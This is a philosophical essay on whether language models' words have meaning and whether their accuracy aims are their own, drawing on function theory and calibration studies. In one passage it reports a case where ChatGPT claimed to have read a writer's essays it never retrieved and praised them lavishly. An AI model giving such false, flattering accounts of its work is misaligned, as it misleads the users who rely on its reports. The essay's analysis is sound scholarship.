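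Millikan's theory shows how something can owe its function to a maker and still really have it. An artifact's derived proper function comes from its maker's intention, but the artifact itself succeeds or fails at it, just as the chameleon's colour is itself supposed to match the rock. Millikan also traces the functions of intentions back to evolution, so she can agree with Dennett that people and artifacts both owe their functions to something earlier, without concluding that either has them only figuratively.

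Her theory also implies something different about the two-bitser. Since she assigns a user's purpose to the user's behaviour, the detector in Panama is still for detecting US quarters. When it accepts a quarter-balboa, it makes a mistake, though one that is useful to its new owner. If the factory then made more of these detectors because the earlier ones had worked well in Panama, the new ones would be for detecting quarter-balboas.

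Searle would object to all of this. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argues that even a heart has the function of pumping blood only relative to observers who value survival. The history of hearts includes only causes and effects, and we supply the standard. If he is right, the missing premise is true of every function, and training could not give a network a standard of its own. It would also follow that the aboutness of our thoughts can't depend on biological functions, or it would be relative to observers too. Searle accepts this consequence because he never thought aboutness depended on biological functions.

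### Sentences that nobody meant

The same problem arises in arguments over whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her remark false, although it would be true on the other reading of "bat". So her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she is talking about. To have that intention, she only needs a concept of the animal that explains why she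 used the word, and the intention needn't be conscious or elaborate.

They think nothing plays this role when a model outputs "bat", so there is no fact about which kind it means. They say readers give the output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as we might if an ant crawling on sand happened to trace the words. If we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it outputs a sentence about bats, we can still learn something true by reading "bat" as the animal. But ersatz meaning is closer to Searle's lawn than to his French sentence.

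Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case depends on a questionable description of how models work. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only when the word enters the network. As Jumbly Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, later layers replace that vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. According to Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, training pushes the vectors for some occurrences of "racket" in a direction that helps to predict words like "tennis" and "serve", and the vectors for others toward words like "din" and "banging". So a model can have an internal state that corresponds to one sense of a word and explains why the word appears in its output. That is at least similar to what Hattiangadi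 and Schoubye require of Sita.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which doesn't depend on these details. Suppose people had always written the same strings of words but meant very different things by them. Training would have produced the same weights, and the model would give the same outputs, so nothing inside the network can determine what its words mean. But a photocopier would also produce the same pages in that world, and they accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. They explain that the copier preserves a text that Carson wrote with the right intentions. A language model usually preserves no particular text, so the question is whether words keep their meanings when a machine puts them into new sentences.

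Stone and Stojnić point out that three tempting claims can't all be true: chatbot outputs are meaningful, meaningful outputs require an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić accept it and reject the second, for people as well as machines.

Stone and Stojnić's best evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. Her answer is false, and she loses the point, even though she never intended to say "rats". On their view, what someone has said depends on which word speech production selected and on the chain of earlier uses that connects this word to its origin. For example, "racket" meaning a noise goes back to Middle English, while the tennis "racket" goes back through French to Arabic. The selected word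 has its conventional meaning, whatever the speaker had in mind. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

The slip shows that a speaker needn't intend each word she says. It is weaker evidence that meaning requires no intentions at all, because the contestant did intend to speak English and to answer the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this general intention gives "rats" its English meaning, and that a chatbot doesn't have even a general intention.

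Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the word "him" could refer to either man. They argue that rules of language settle the reference once we know how the two clauses are connected. If Liz poked him because of the tickling, "him" refers to Phil, and if the sentence merely lists two similar events, it refers to Stanley. They give good evidence that such rules can override what a speaker obviously meant. But something still has to determine which connection the sentence expresses. In conversation we would naturally say that the speaker's intention determines it, but it is less clear what would for a chatbot. Grindrod also says that accounting for such words needs much more work.

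### The language community as a source of functions

If chatbot sentences are meaningful, their meaning could still come from the designers. Stone and Stojnić think this happens in older systems, such as programs that turn weather simulation results into written forecasts. Engineers decide which words should report which data. Haugeland's 1981 account of derived meaning fits such programs well. On his account, we interpret a system by finding a reading of its outputs that consistently makes sense given its inputs and its other outputs.

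But nobody at the company decides that a chatbot should refer to a user's essays as "those pieces". Wheeler would answer that a general intention to build something that gives true answers also covers sentences no one foresaw. That might explain why a false answer is a failure, but not why "rain" means rain, which it did long before anyone designed a chatbot.

Grindrod's explanation uses Millikan's theory of language, on which a word or grammatical form survives because it is useful to both speakers and hearers. People keep saying "rain" partly because hearers take them to be talking about rain, and hearers keep doing so because it is often helpful. Millikan calls the effect that keeps a form in use its stabilizing function. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and a particular sentence has this function even if it fails to produce one.

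Suppose a model outputs "rain" partly because the word had this use in its training texts. The new occurrence then belongs to the same line of copies and has the same function. That function comes from the language community, a third possible source besides makers and training. It doesn't depend on the model having intentions, on what the engineers wanted, or on which weights training strengthened.

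The ant's trail has no such function, because the history of the word doesn't explain the shape of the trail. Grindrod also wants to exclude a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, arguing that its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use the word. This seems hard to justify, since the program's table of common word pairs also exists because people used those words to communicate. Stone and Stojnić are more permissive and accept the output of a program that only combines and paraphrases retrieved passages.

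Meaning that comes from the community may still be borrowed, but people borrow meaning in this way too. Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers can add to the practice because they have dealings with the thing named, while consumers rely on what others pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can all talk about Aristotle. A language model differs from people in that it is a consumer of every name it uses.

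The community's standard can conflict with the other two. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it said it would read them as an editor would. According to Stone and Stojnić, it never retrieved the essays but praised them lavishly anyway. They trace this sort of flattery to training that rewards the answers human raters prefer. The praise may therefore have been just what training selected for, but the claims about reading were still false because of what the words mean in English, and would have been false even if the company had wanted a flatterer.

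How much this helps with the 0.7 for "rain" depends on what we count as the output. If a chatbot writes "There was a 70% chance of rain", its sentence must meet the same standard of accuracy as anyone else's. But the probability that a network gives to the token "rain" is not an English sentence. Most chatbot users never see such probabilities, and what hearers learn from them is not why people have kept using them. Engineers and linguists who regularly read them as estimates may be starting to change that. For now, though, the language community gives a network's words a much clearer function than it gives the probabilities behind them.

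A model can output a sentence that has a public meaning without meaning anything by it. Stone and Stojnić set aside the question of whether the model means anything. They think that when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is true whether or not Claude means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A railway departure board can also display a false time, and nobody concludes that the board was trying to get it right.

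## What would make an accuracy aim the model's own

The aim of getting a departure board's times right belongs to the railway. Anyone who thinks that a language model's accuracy aim belongs to the model has to say how the model differs from the board. Philosophers writing about organisms, machines and beliefs have proposed at least four differences that might matter:

- **Independence:** the thing has its function whatever anyone intends.
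- **Benefit:** performing the function is good for the thing that has it.
- **Self-maintenance:** the thing helps to keep itself in existence by performing the function.
- **Regulation:** the thing adjusts its own states toward the aim.

### Independence

The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor thought that even a tree has a good of its own, because it has goals. Critics replied that machines have goals too. As Moosavi explains in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Taylor answered that a machine's goals derive from human purposes, while a living thing's goals are independent of them.

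Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, thinks a machine can have ends of its own even if we have to mention a designer's intentions to explain why it has them. If he had a child and influenced her choice of career, a promotion would still be good for her, even if nobody could explain her preferences without mentioning him.

Moosavi replies that Basl considers the wrong kind of dependence. People cause cars to exist, but they also determine that a car's function is to carry passengers rather than to make noise. If a car came into existence in a world without people, it could still move, but moving would not be its function.

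Suppose an engineer starts a training run, her company cancels the project, and everyone forgets the job, which continues for a month on an otherwise idle machine. During that month nobody has any plans for the network, but training still strengthens whatever lowers the log loss. An etiologist would say that parts formed during that month have training-conferred functions, just as other parts do, so the network passes the independence test. Moosavi would disagree, because she thinks a function requires someone or something that benefits when it is performed, and nobody benefits from the forgotten network.

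### Benefit

Basl argues that if a maple tree has interests because its parts are organized toward ends, then machines have interests for the same reason. He calls these teleo interests. A network organized to give accurate probabilities would then have an interest in giving "rain" a probability of 0.4 when writers use the word four times in ten. On this account the benefit test adds almost nothing, since anything with an end benefits from achieving it.

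Basl can grant such interests freely because he thinks they hardly matter morally. In his view, people may have themselves sterilized, even though this frustrates the ends of their reproductive organs. He also thinks biologists could permissibly grow and destroy a million trees to learn about the origins of plant life, if this had no other bad effects. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* poses a dilemma for those who think all living things matter morally. If a history of selection gives plants a morally important good, it also gives one to many other things that nobody wants to protect.

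In that book, according to Moosavi, Basl says that an organism has an end only if there was selection for it among individual organisms in the ancestral population. He wants to avoid deciding whether a whole organism has the ends of its parts. If we apply the same restriction to networks, a single training run gives ends to a network's parts but not to the whole network, because it selects only among those parts. Developers do select among whole networks when they train several and copy the most accurate one. Basl's 2014 paper also allows a machine to get ends more easily, through intentional design.

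Moosavi's main objection is that the thing with an end may not be the thing that benefits. A person's eyes are for seeing, but it is the person who benefits from their seeing. A Merino sheep's long wool serves the people who bred the sheep, but the sheep also has ends that don't depend on them, such as staying alive, so some things are good for the sheep itself.

It is hard to find anything comparable in a pretrained network. If the 0.7 for "rain" should have been 0.4, a linguist's measurements may be worse, but it is unclear how the network is worse off. An inaccurate probability does lead to changes in the weights during training, but those changes harm the network only if it has some stake in staying as it is.

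A network that minded being wrong would have such a stake. Basl thinks conscious beings have psychological interests because they have attitudes. He imagines a creature that feels the sensations we call pain but cannot dislike them, and he thinks causing those sensations would not harm it. In 2014 he saw no evidence that any machine was conscious, let alone that it had attitudes. Log loss doesn't help us tell whether later systems mind being wrong, because a network can minimise it with or without minding anything.

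### Self-maintenance

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* that, on standard etiological theories, saying that a heart has a function tells us nothing about what the heart now does for the animal. They propose to base functions on how a living thing currently maintains itself.

Their simplest example of self-maintenance is a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, so it persists partly because of its own effects. They call this circular dependence "closure". But they don't think a flame's parts have functions, because they all contribute to one pattern. A cell also maintains itself, but it produces distinct parts that contribute in different ways. For example, its membrane keeps chemicals at suitable concentrations, and its DNA serves as a template for replacing proteins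 that decay.

On their definition, a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. The system's organization helps to produce and maintain it.
3. The system produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which helps keep the body alive, and the body builds and repairs the heart. Mossio and colleagues think this explains where the standard comes from. An organism has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist, so its activity matters to it independently of any observer. *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (Mossio and Bich 2014) therefore calls this kind of organization intrinsically teleological, meaning that its purposes come from within.

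The 2009 paper leaves artifacts for later work, though it says the account should cover them. Ordinary artifacts don't seem to have purposes of this inner kind. A chair doesn't keep itself in existence by holding people up, and its purpose depends on the people who sit on it. Moosavi mentions Daniel Nicholson's contrast between the internal teleology of organisms and the external teleology of artifacts.

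A trained network is closer to the chair than to an animal, which would soon die if it stopped all its activity. The file that holds the network's weights will last as long as the disk does, even if nobody runs it, and giving accurate probabilities does nothing to preserve it.

There is more of a loop during training, when parts of the network withstand weight decay because they lower the loss. But an external program keeps them in place. The network neither builds nor repairs this program, which would run just as well if the predictions were terrible. So the second condition is not met.

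The network's accuracy might have a function in a larger system, such as a company that uses the network, but accuracy would then be the company's aim rather than the network's. Accurate networks help the company make good products, and the income pays for electricity, repairs and more training. Perhaps the company then maintains itself in the relevant way, and the network's accuracy has a function in it, as the heart's pumping has a function in the body.

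Self-maintenance may also be the wrong test. Moosavi repeats Justin Garson's counterexample of panic disorder. An attack makes people watch anxiously for bodily sensations, which makes another attack more likely. They also avoid the situation that set off the attack, so they have fewer chances to discover that their fears are false. The disorder sustains itself through several distinct mechanisms, but doctors don't regard them as working properly. An aim can also be someone's own without helping them survive. An astronomer can care about being right about distant galaxies even though a mistake would not endanger her.

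### Regulation

The astronomer's beliefs suggest a test more closely tied to accuracy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, philosophers have taken the idea that beliefs aim at truth to be about the believer's intentions, a function that regulates thinking, or a norm. David Velleman uses regulation to explain what makes something a belief.

Velleman points out that assuming, imagining and believing all involve treating something as true. Someone may assume for the sake of argument that rain stopped the match, and keep the assumption for as long as it is useful. If she believes it, she will tend to give it up when she sees evidence against it. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a set of course notes on Velleman, gives two possible explanations. She may intend to accept the claim only if it is true, or evolution, education or training may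 have designed one of her cognitive systems to have that result. Velleman needs the second, subpersonal explanation because people form most of their beliefs automatically, as they usually do when they hear drumming on the roof and believe that it is raining.

The subpersonal version looks promising for networks because they don't need intentions to satisfy it. Pretraining also involves regulation in an obvious sense, since it compares the network's probabilities with real text and corrects the network accordingly.

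But the training program makes this comparison, and only during training. If the finished network gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 and the text continues with "fog", no part of the network compares the 0.7 with the actual next word. The weights stay the same, and the network will give "rain" the same probability for the same text tomorrow.

When a network writes its own text, there is no independent outcome to compare with its probabilities, because the program that runs it picks each token at random according to them. If the network gives "rain" a probability of 70%, "rain" will come up about seven times in ten, unless the operators have altered the probabilities. The output will match the probabilities even if they are wrong about how people write.

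However, regulation in Velleman's sense doesn't require checking results. Shah and Velleman (2005) say in *Doxastic Deliberation* that it consists partly in responsiveness to evidence, and a finished network does respond to evidence. A good network will lower its probability for "rain" if the text mentions a three-week drought, and raise its probability for "fog" if the text has already blamed fog for five cancelled matches. The weights don't change, but they produce these responses because such responses lowered the loss during training. So the 0.7 is regulated for accuracy in roughly the way an automatic belief is regulated for truth.

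A person who believes that it is raining can look outside and revise that belief. A network with fixed weights gives a new probability for a longer text, but it stores no estimate for the earlier text that it could correct. Regulation therefore applies to how the network forms an estimate, but not to whether it keeps one.

Passing this test would not show that a network has beliefs. The course notes report a counterexample from a philosopher named Rosen, in which a teacher asks you to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. You try to imagine only what really happened, but that doesn't make you believe what you imagine.

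Passing this test also wouldn't show that the 0.7 ought to be accurate. Velleman once thought that if a truth-tracking mechanism regulates an attitude, the attitude is correct only if it is true. He abandoned this view in his paper with Shah because how something ought to turn out doesn't always follow from how it is regulated. They now think that this standard of correctness is part of the concept of belief, and that we apply it whenever we think of an attitude as a belief. If they are right, we need something besides regulation, such as the network's training history, to explain why an inaccurate 0.7 is a mistake.

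### The heart does not track fitness

A defender of the network could reply that natural selection favoured hearts because they helped animals survive and reproduce. A heart has the function of pumping blood even though nothing in it measures whether the animal survives or reproduces. So the fact that nothing computes a loss after training is no reason to deny that the network's outputs have the function of being accurate.

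This reply is right about functions but less helpful about ownership, since few people think that a heart aims at anything. The body does, however, regulate blood pressure. When sensors in the arteries detect that the pressure is too high, the nervous system slows the heart. Blood pressure is only indirectly related to fitness, so by analogy it would be unfair to require a finished network to track log loss. But a pretrained network has no counterpart to the pressure sensor, because nothing signals how inaccurate its last probability was.

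### Systems with goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also uses the example of the heart to argue that something can have a function without being an agent. He wants to explain why systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents but systems trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input.

Butlin begins with Dretske's theory, on which learned responses like a rat's bar-pressing count as actions. He thinks its conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, a network that labels images, learned to output "panda" in response to a pattern of activity that occurs with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

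According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to what its outputs lead to. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output can change the next input, and the reward may come much later. A system can therefore learn to produce an output because that output makes a later reward possible.

Suppose a model can answer a question immediately and be right 60% of the time, or first write "Let me check" and then be right 90% of the time. Only right answers earn a reward, which is 1. One of Butlin's examples is Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect after taking an action a in a situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

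R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ is a number that can make later rewards count for less. If the current estimate for writing "Let me check" is 0.5, the next estimate is 0.9 and γ is 1, the result is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The estimate rises although writing those words earned nothing in itself.

Developers usually train language models with methods that give credit to whole answers. This probably makes no difference to Butlin's view, which also accepts a simpler method that averages the total reward that followed each action.

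On his view, parts of a system can have functions, but only whole systems that have learned in this way can have goals. A model that has only been pretrained is not an agent, because its predictions never affected which text it saw next. When people use it to write, its outputs become its inputs, but it hasn't learned to exploit this. So some of its parts may have the function of making its probabilities accurate, but accuracy is not a goal of the network.

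Butlin holds that whether a system is an agent depends on its history. An agent remains one after its developers stop training it, even though it can no longer learn, but a second system trained by supervised learning to copy its behaviour exactly would not be an agent.

Butlin mentions reinforcement learning for language models without saying whether it makes them agents. His conditions suggest that it usually does, because each token a model writes becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole answer. An exception would be a model that gave only one-token answers to unrelated questions. Butlin excludes a similar case, in which a system learns which of several options yields the most reward but its choices never change its situation.

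The goal a model acquires in this way need not be accuracy. Suppose human writers begin such answers with "Let me check" 20% of the time. Log loss favours a probability of 0.2 for those words, while the reward pushes it toward 1. The training that gives the model a goal then makes this probability a less accurate estimate of how often writers use those words. Developers can instead reward accuracy, as Damani and colleagues did for stated confidence, but this kind of training doesn't require them to.

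Butlin's view also has the odd consequence that a system trained only to predict the weather could never have accuracy as a goal, however well it predicted, because its forecasts don't affect the weather. A human forecaster's don't either, yet accuracy can be her goal. Butlin could reply that she is already an agent because of everything else she has learned to do, and that she brings this agency to her forecasts. That is plausible, but it means that his criterion is a more direct test of which things are agents than of whose aim accuracy is.

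### Facts and choices of test

The tests give different results even for a heart. Its function doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and the heart helps maintain the body that maintains it. But on Moosavi's view the animal benefits, not the heart, and on Butlin's view the heart has no goals. So it's unsurprising that a network can pass one test and fail another.

Some disagreements about a particular model are about facts. Researchers can investigate whether its parts persisted because they lowered the loss, and whether its own outputs affected what it saw during training. Whether a model has attitudes is also a factual question, but a much harder one. Engineers can also change the facts by letting a model keep training on whatever it reads. The training program would then keep comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes for as long as people use the model. Whether that comparison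 belongs to the model would still depend partly on whether we count the training program as part of it.

But two people could agree about all of this and still disagree about whether a pretrained network's accuracy aim is its own, and more evidence about the network would not resolve their disagreement. An etiologist may require only a standard that would still apply if the engineers changed their minds, and she can say that the network has one. Someone who requires a stake in the outcome, or a goal in Butlin's sense, will say that the aim is not the network's own.

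Which test to use depends on why someone is asking about ownership. A linguist who wants to know whether the 0.7 is still a mistake after the network's makers lose interest needs only the independence test. To find out whether the network will correct the mistake, she needs the regulation test, and to find out whether the mistake is bad for the network, she needs the benefit test.

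## Whether the accuracy is about text or about the world

Even if accuracy is a network's own aim, we still need to know whether its probabilities are supposed to be accurate about text or about the world. The difference is easy to miss with the probability for "rain", because writers who say that rain stopped a match are usually right. It is clearer when many people write the same false thing.

Suppose texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" the other 30%, and nothing earlier in the text shows which will follow. The capital is Canberra. We can score a network's probability for "Canberra" against the texts, as pretraining does, or against the fact, as though "Canberra" were always the right continuation.

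| Probability of "Canberra" | Average log loss on the texts | Log loss against the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

A network that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 is much closer to the truth than one that gives it 0.7. But the first network's log loss on the texts is more than twice as high, because it gives only 0.01 to a word that comes up three times in ten. Further training on these texts would push the 0.99 back down toward 0.7.

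Real texts usually contain clues about their source. Suppose half of these texts come from reference works, which say "Canberra" 98% of the time, and half from a forum whose users say it 42% of the time. The overall share is still 70%. A network that can tell the two sources apart can lower its average loss from 0.611 to 0.389 by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 in reference works and 0.42 in forum posts. Its predictions become more accurate about the world where writers are reliable, but in forum posts it now gives Sydney a higher probability than Canberra.

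### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use this difference to argue that models that have only been pretrained have no beliefs. They say that learning things from a model doesn't show that it has beliefs, since we can also learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed by. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent things in the world, but deny that these states are beliefs.

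Their first premise is about what distinguishes belief from other ways of representing something. You make no mistake if you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, but if you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it gives you more confidence in the kitchen. Like Velleman, they connect belief with truth. They hold that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a state without that standard is not a belief.

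They then argue that pretraining sets a different standard. Pretraining adjusts a network until its probabilities match the training text as closely as possible, so the network is supposed to match the text, and its internal states are supposed to help. A state is defective if it contributes to the wrong probabilities for the next token. By this standard, a state that helps to give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 is not defective.

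Hofweber and colleagues accept that a network may learn to predict text by building a world model, an internal representation of the world and of the people who write about it, and that this model may be largely true. But they think a false, simpler world model might sometimes be the most efficient way to learn the text. That model would still do everything it was supposed to do, because a pretrained network is judged by how well it predicts text, and truth is useful only when it helps with that.

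Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet people track the truth in at least some domains. Hofweber and colleagues could agree, since they allow that a pretrained network may track the truth too. But they still need to explain why truth is the standard for human beliefs if evolution selected for reproduction. If the only standard were whether a belief helps us reproduce, nothing would be wrong with the would-be chef's false belief as long as her confidence helped her have children. Whatever explains why truth is the standard for human beliefs might apply to networks too.

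On an etiological theory, hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped animals reproduce, and states in a network could get their functions in a similar way. If a state lowered the loss by keeping track of which city is Australia's capital, then keeping track of that is plausibly its function, and the state fails if it registers Sydney. This seems right for some parts of a network, though not for a part that helped because it was false. It doesn't apply to the network's output, which lowers the loss by matching what writers say, including their mistakes. A pretrained network could therefore contain states that are supposed to be true about Australia, even though its probability for "Canberra" is only supposed to be true of texts about Australia.

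### How later training can change the standard

Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can supply the missing standard. When human raters reward a model for truthful answers, among other things, training can select internal states for contributing to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what those states are supposed to achieve. They suggest that developers could also supply it by connecting a model to a camera so that its states respond to what is there, or by pretraining it on text chosen for being true, since text that was true by accident wouldn't be enough.

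Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give a more general reason to think that later training can change what a model is for. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and added colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the product to lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. They think fine-tuning makes language models more like Play-Doh, because developers optimize them further for answering questions and giving advice.

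Suppose a quiz company uses a pretrained network without further training. This is like using WD-40 as a lubricant, and on this view the network's 0.7 probability for "Canberra" is still supposed to match how people write. If the company instead trains the network to answer correctly until it gives "Canberra" 0.99, the network becomes more like Play-Doh. The 0.99 is then no longer a mistake, even though it is a worse estimate of what writers say.

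But unlike Play-Doh, which stopped being a wallpaper cleaner, a fine-tuned model may keep its earlier function alongside the new one. Hofweber and colleagues think such a model can be under conflicting requirements. If it gives inconsistent answers, it may be failing to be truthful or succeeding at matching the inconsistent text it learned from. To separate the two, they suggest pretraining a model from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control.

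*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is less optimistic about fine-tuning. It also disputes Hofweber and colleagues' starting assumption that a pretrained model's states represent the world. If those states represent only co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), then the 0.7 is an excellent estimate about texts, not about Australia. If fine-tuning only redirects representation toward human beliefs, the later 0.99 is about what people think the capital is.

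These views differ if all the raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia. They would reward "Sydney", and training would make the model more likely to say it. The model's states would then be correct if they are about human beliefs, but false and defective if they are supposed to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from raters may connect a model only to what the raters believe. They leave the problem open, adding that a camera likewise shows only how things appear and that philosophers have long had similar worries about human perception.

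When people rate a model's answers, training seems to select for answers that match human beliefs rather than for true ones. The raters are right on most questions, so the rewarded answers are usually both true and believed, but when the raters are wrong, the reward goes to the answer they believe. Not all post-training depends on opinion in this way. If a program runs the code a model has written and rewards the model when the code works, the reward does not depend on what anyone believes. It is then much more plausible that training selects for something beyond human beliefs.

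Other philosophers think text alone can be enough for content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think at least some models already have such content, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls it a live empirical possibility for models trained only on text. On the latter view, a structural correspondence between a model's internal states and, say, the locations of cities grounds content only if it plays the right role. These arguments make it harder to dismiss a pretrained network's states as merely about words, but they don't change which probability for "Canberra" has the lowest log loss.

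Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to any view on which fine-tuned chatbots can refer to things in the world but pretrained models cannot. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that fine-tuning doesn't change it. On such a view, the two models would be identical, but only the fine-tuned one could refer to Canberra. Since companies constantly copy models, Søgaard thinks this quickly leads to absurd results. Etiological theorists already accept that identical things can have different functions, as Millikan does with an accidental double's heart. They don't need to accept that here, because they can say that training which strengthened and removed nothing gave the model no new function.

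### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers have measured how well models' probabilities match the facts. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

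*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that studies since 2022, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, found that pretrained models' next-token probabilities were generally well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse. Many of these tests used multiple-choice questions, where a single token gives the whole answer.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to open-ended questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. They asked each model every question 50 times, grouped the responses by meaning, and took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were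 well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which developers had trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers use log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but Direct Preference Optimization doesn't use a proper scoring rule.

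Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by asking whether a simple change would lower a model's loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Reducing its confidence to 60% would lower its average loss on those questions by about 0.023 nats, if all answers other than the favoured one are counted as a single outcome. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes these easy improvements.

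To make the adjustment, though, a model must be able to predict its answer before it begins to write. This is easy when the question is the capital of France and hard when it is a mathematics problem that takes many steps. As the theory predicts, pretrained models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. They were usually underconfident, because the most common answer among the 50 responses was almost always right but many responses gave a different one.

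Other results show poorer calibration in pretrained models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 for every base model it tested on mathematical reasoning. The models were overconfident, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers made them more so. The results probably disagree partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways. A model can be well calibrated in how often it gives each answer even if the confidence it states in words is badly wrong.

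In an experiment on stated confidence, Damani and colleagues trained two versions of a pretrained model with about 7 billion weights on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, often after removing paragraphs needed for the answer. One version got the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The other got that reward minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. They then tested both versions on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

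| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Scoring the stated confidence greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On the unfamiliar questions, the improvement was smaller, and the model rewarded only for correct answers was worse calibrated than the pretrained model. In a similar experiment on mathematics, adding the score reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

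Damani and colleagues could not simply have used log loss in place of the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states exactly p, the average reward with the Brier score is

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so a likelier answer always earns more. With log loss the average is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is −0.193 when p is 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so a model with only an even chance of being right would do better to give an answer that it could be sure was wrong. Log loss rewards accurate confidence in both cases, but here the model also chooses what its confidence is about.

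Post-training therefore has no single effect on calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which makes guessing the better policy. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the best training method depends on when one measures confidence. On mathematics problems, fine-tuning on example answers gave the most useful confidence signal for deciding when to stop reasoning early, while reinforcement learning gave the most reliable one for choosing among finished answers.

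### Performance and function

A calibration score measures how well a model's confidence matches some set of correct answers, not whether matching them is the confidence's function. A sign that reads "50%" beside every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, even if someone put it there to advertise a sale. A model can also have the function of giving accurate confidence and perform it badly. This may be true of Damani and colleagues' model on unfamiliar questions, where its error was still 0.21.

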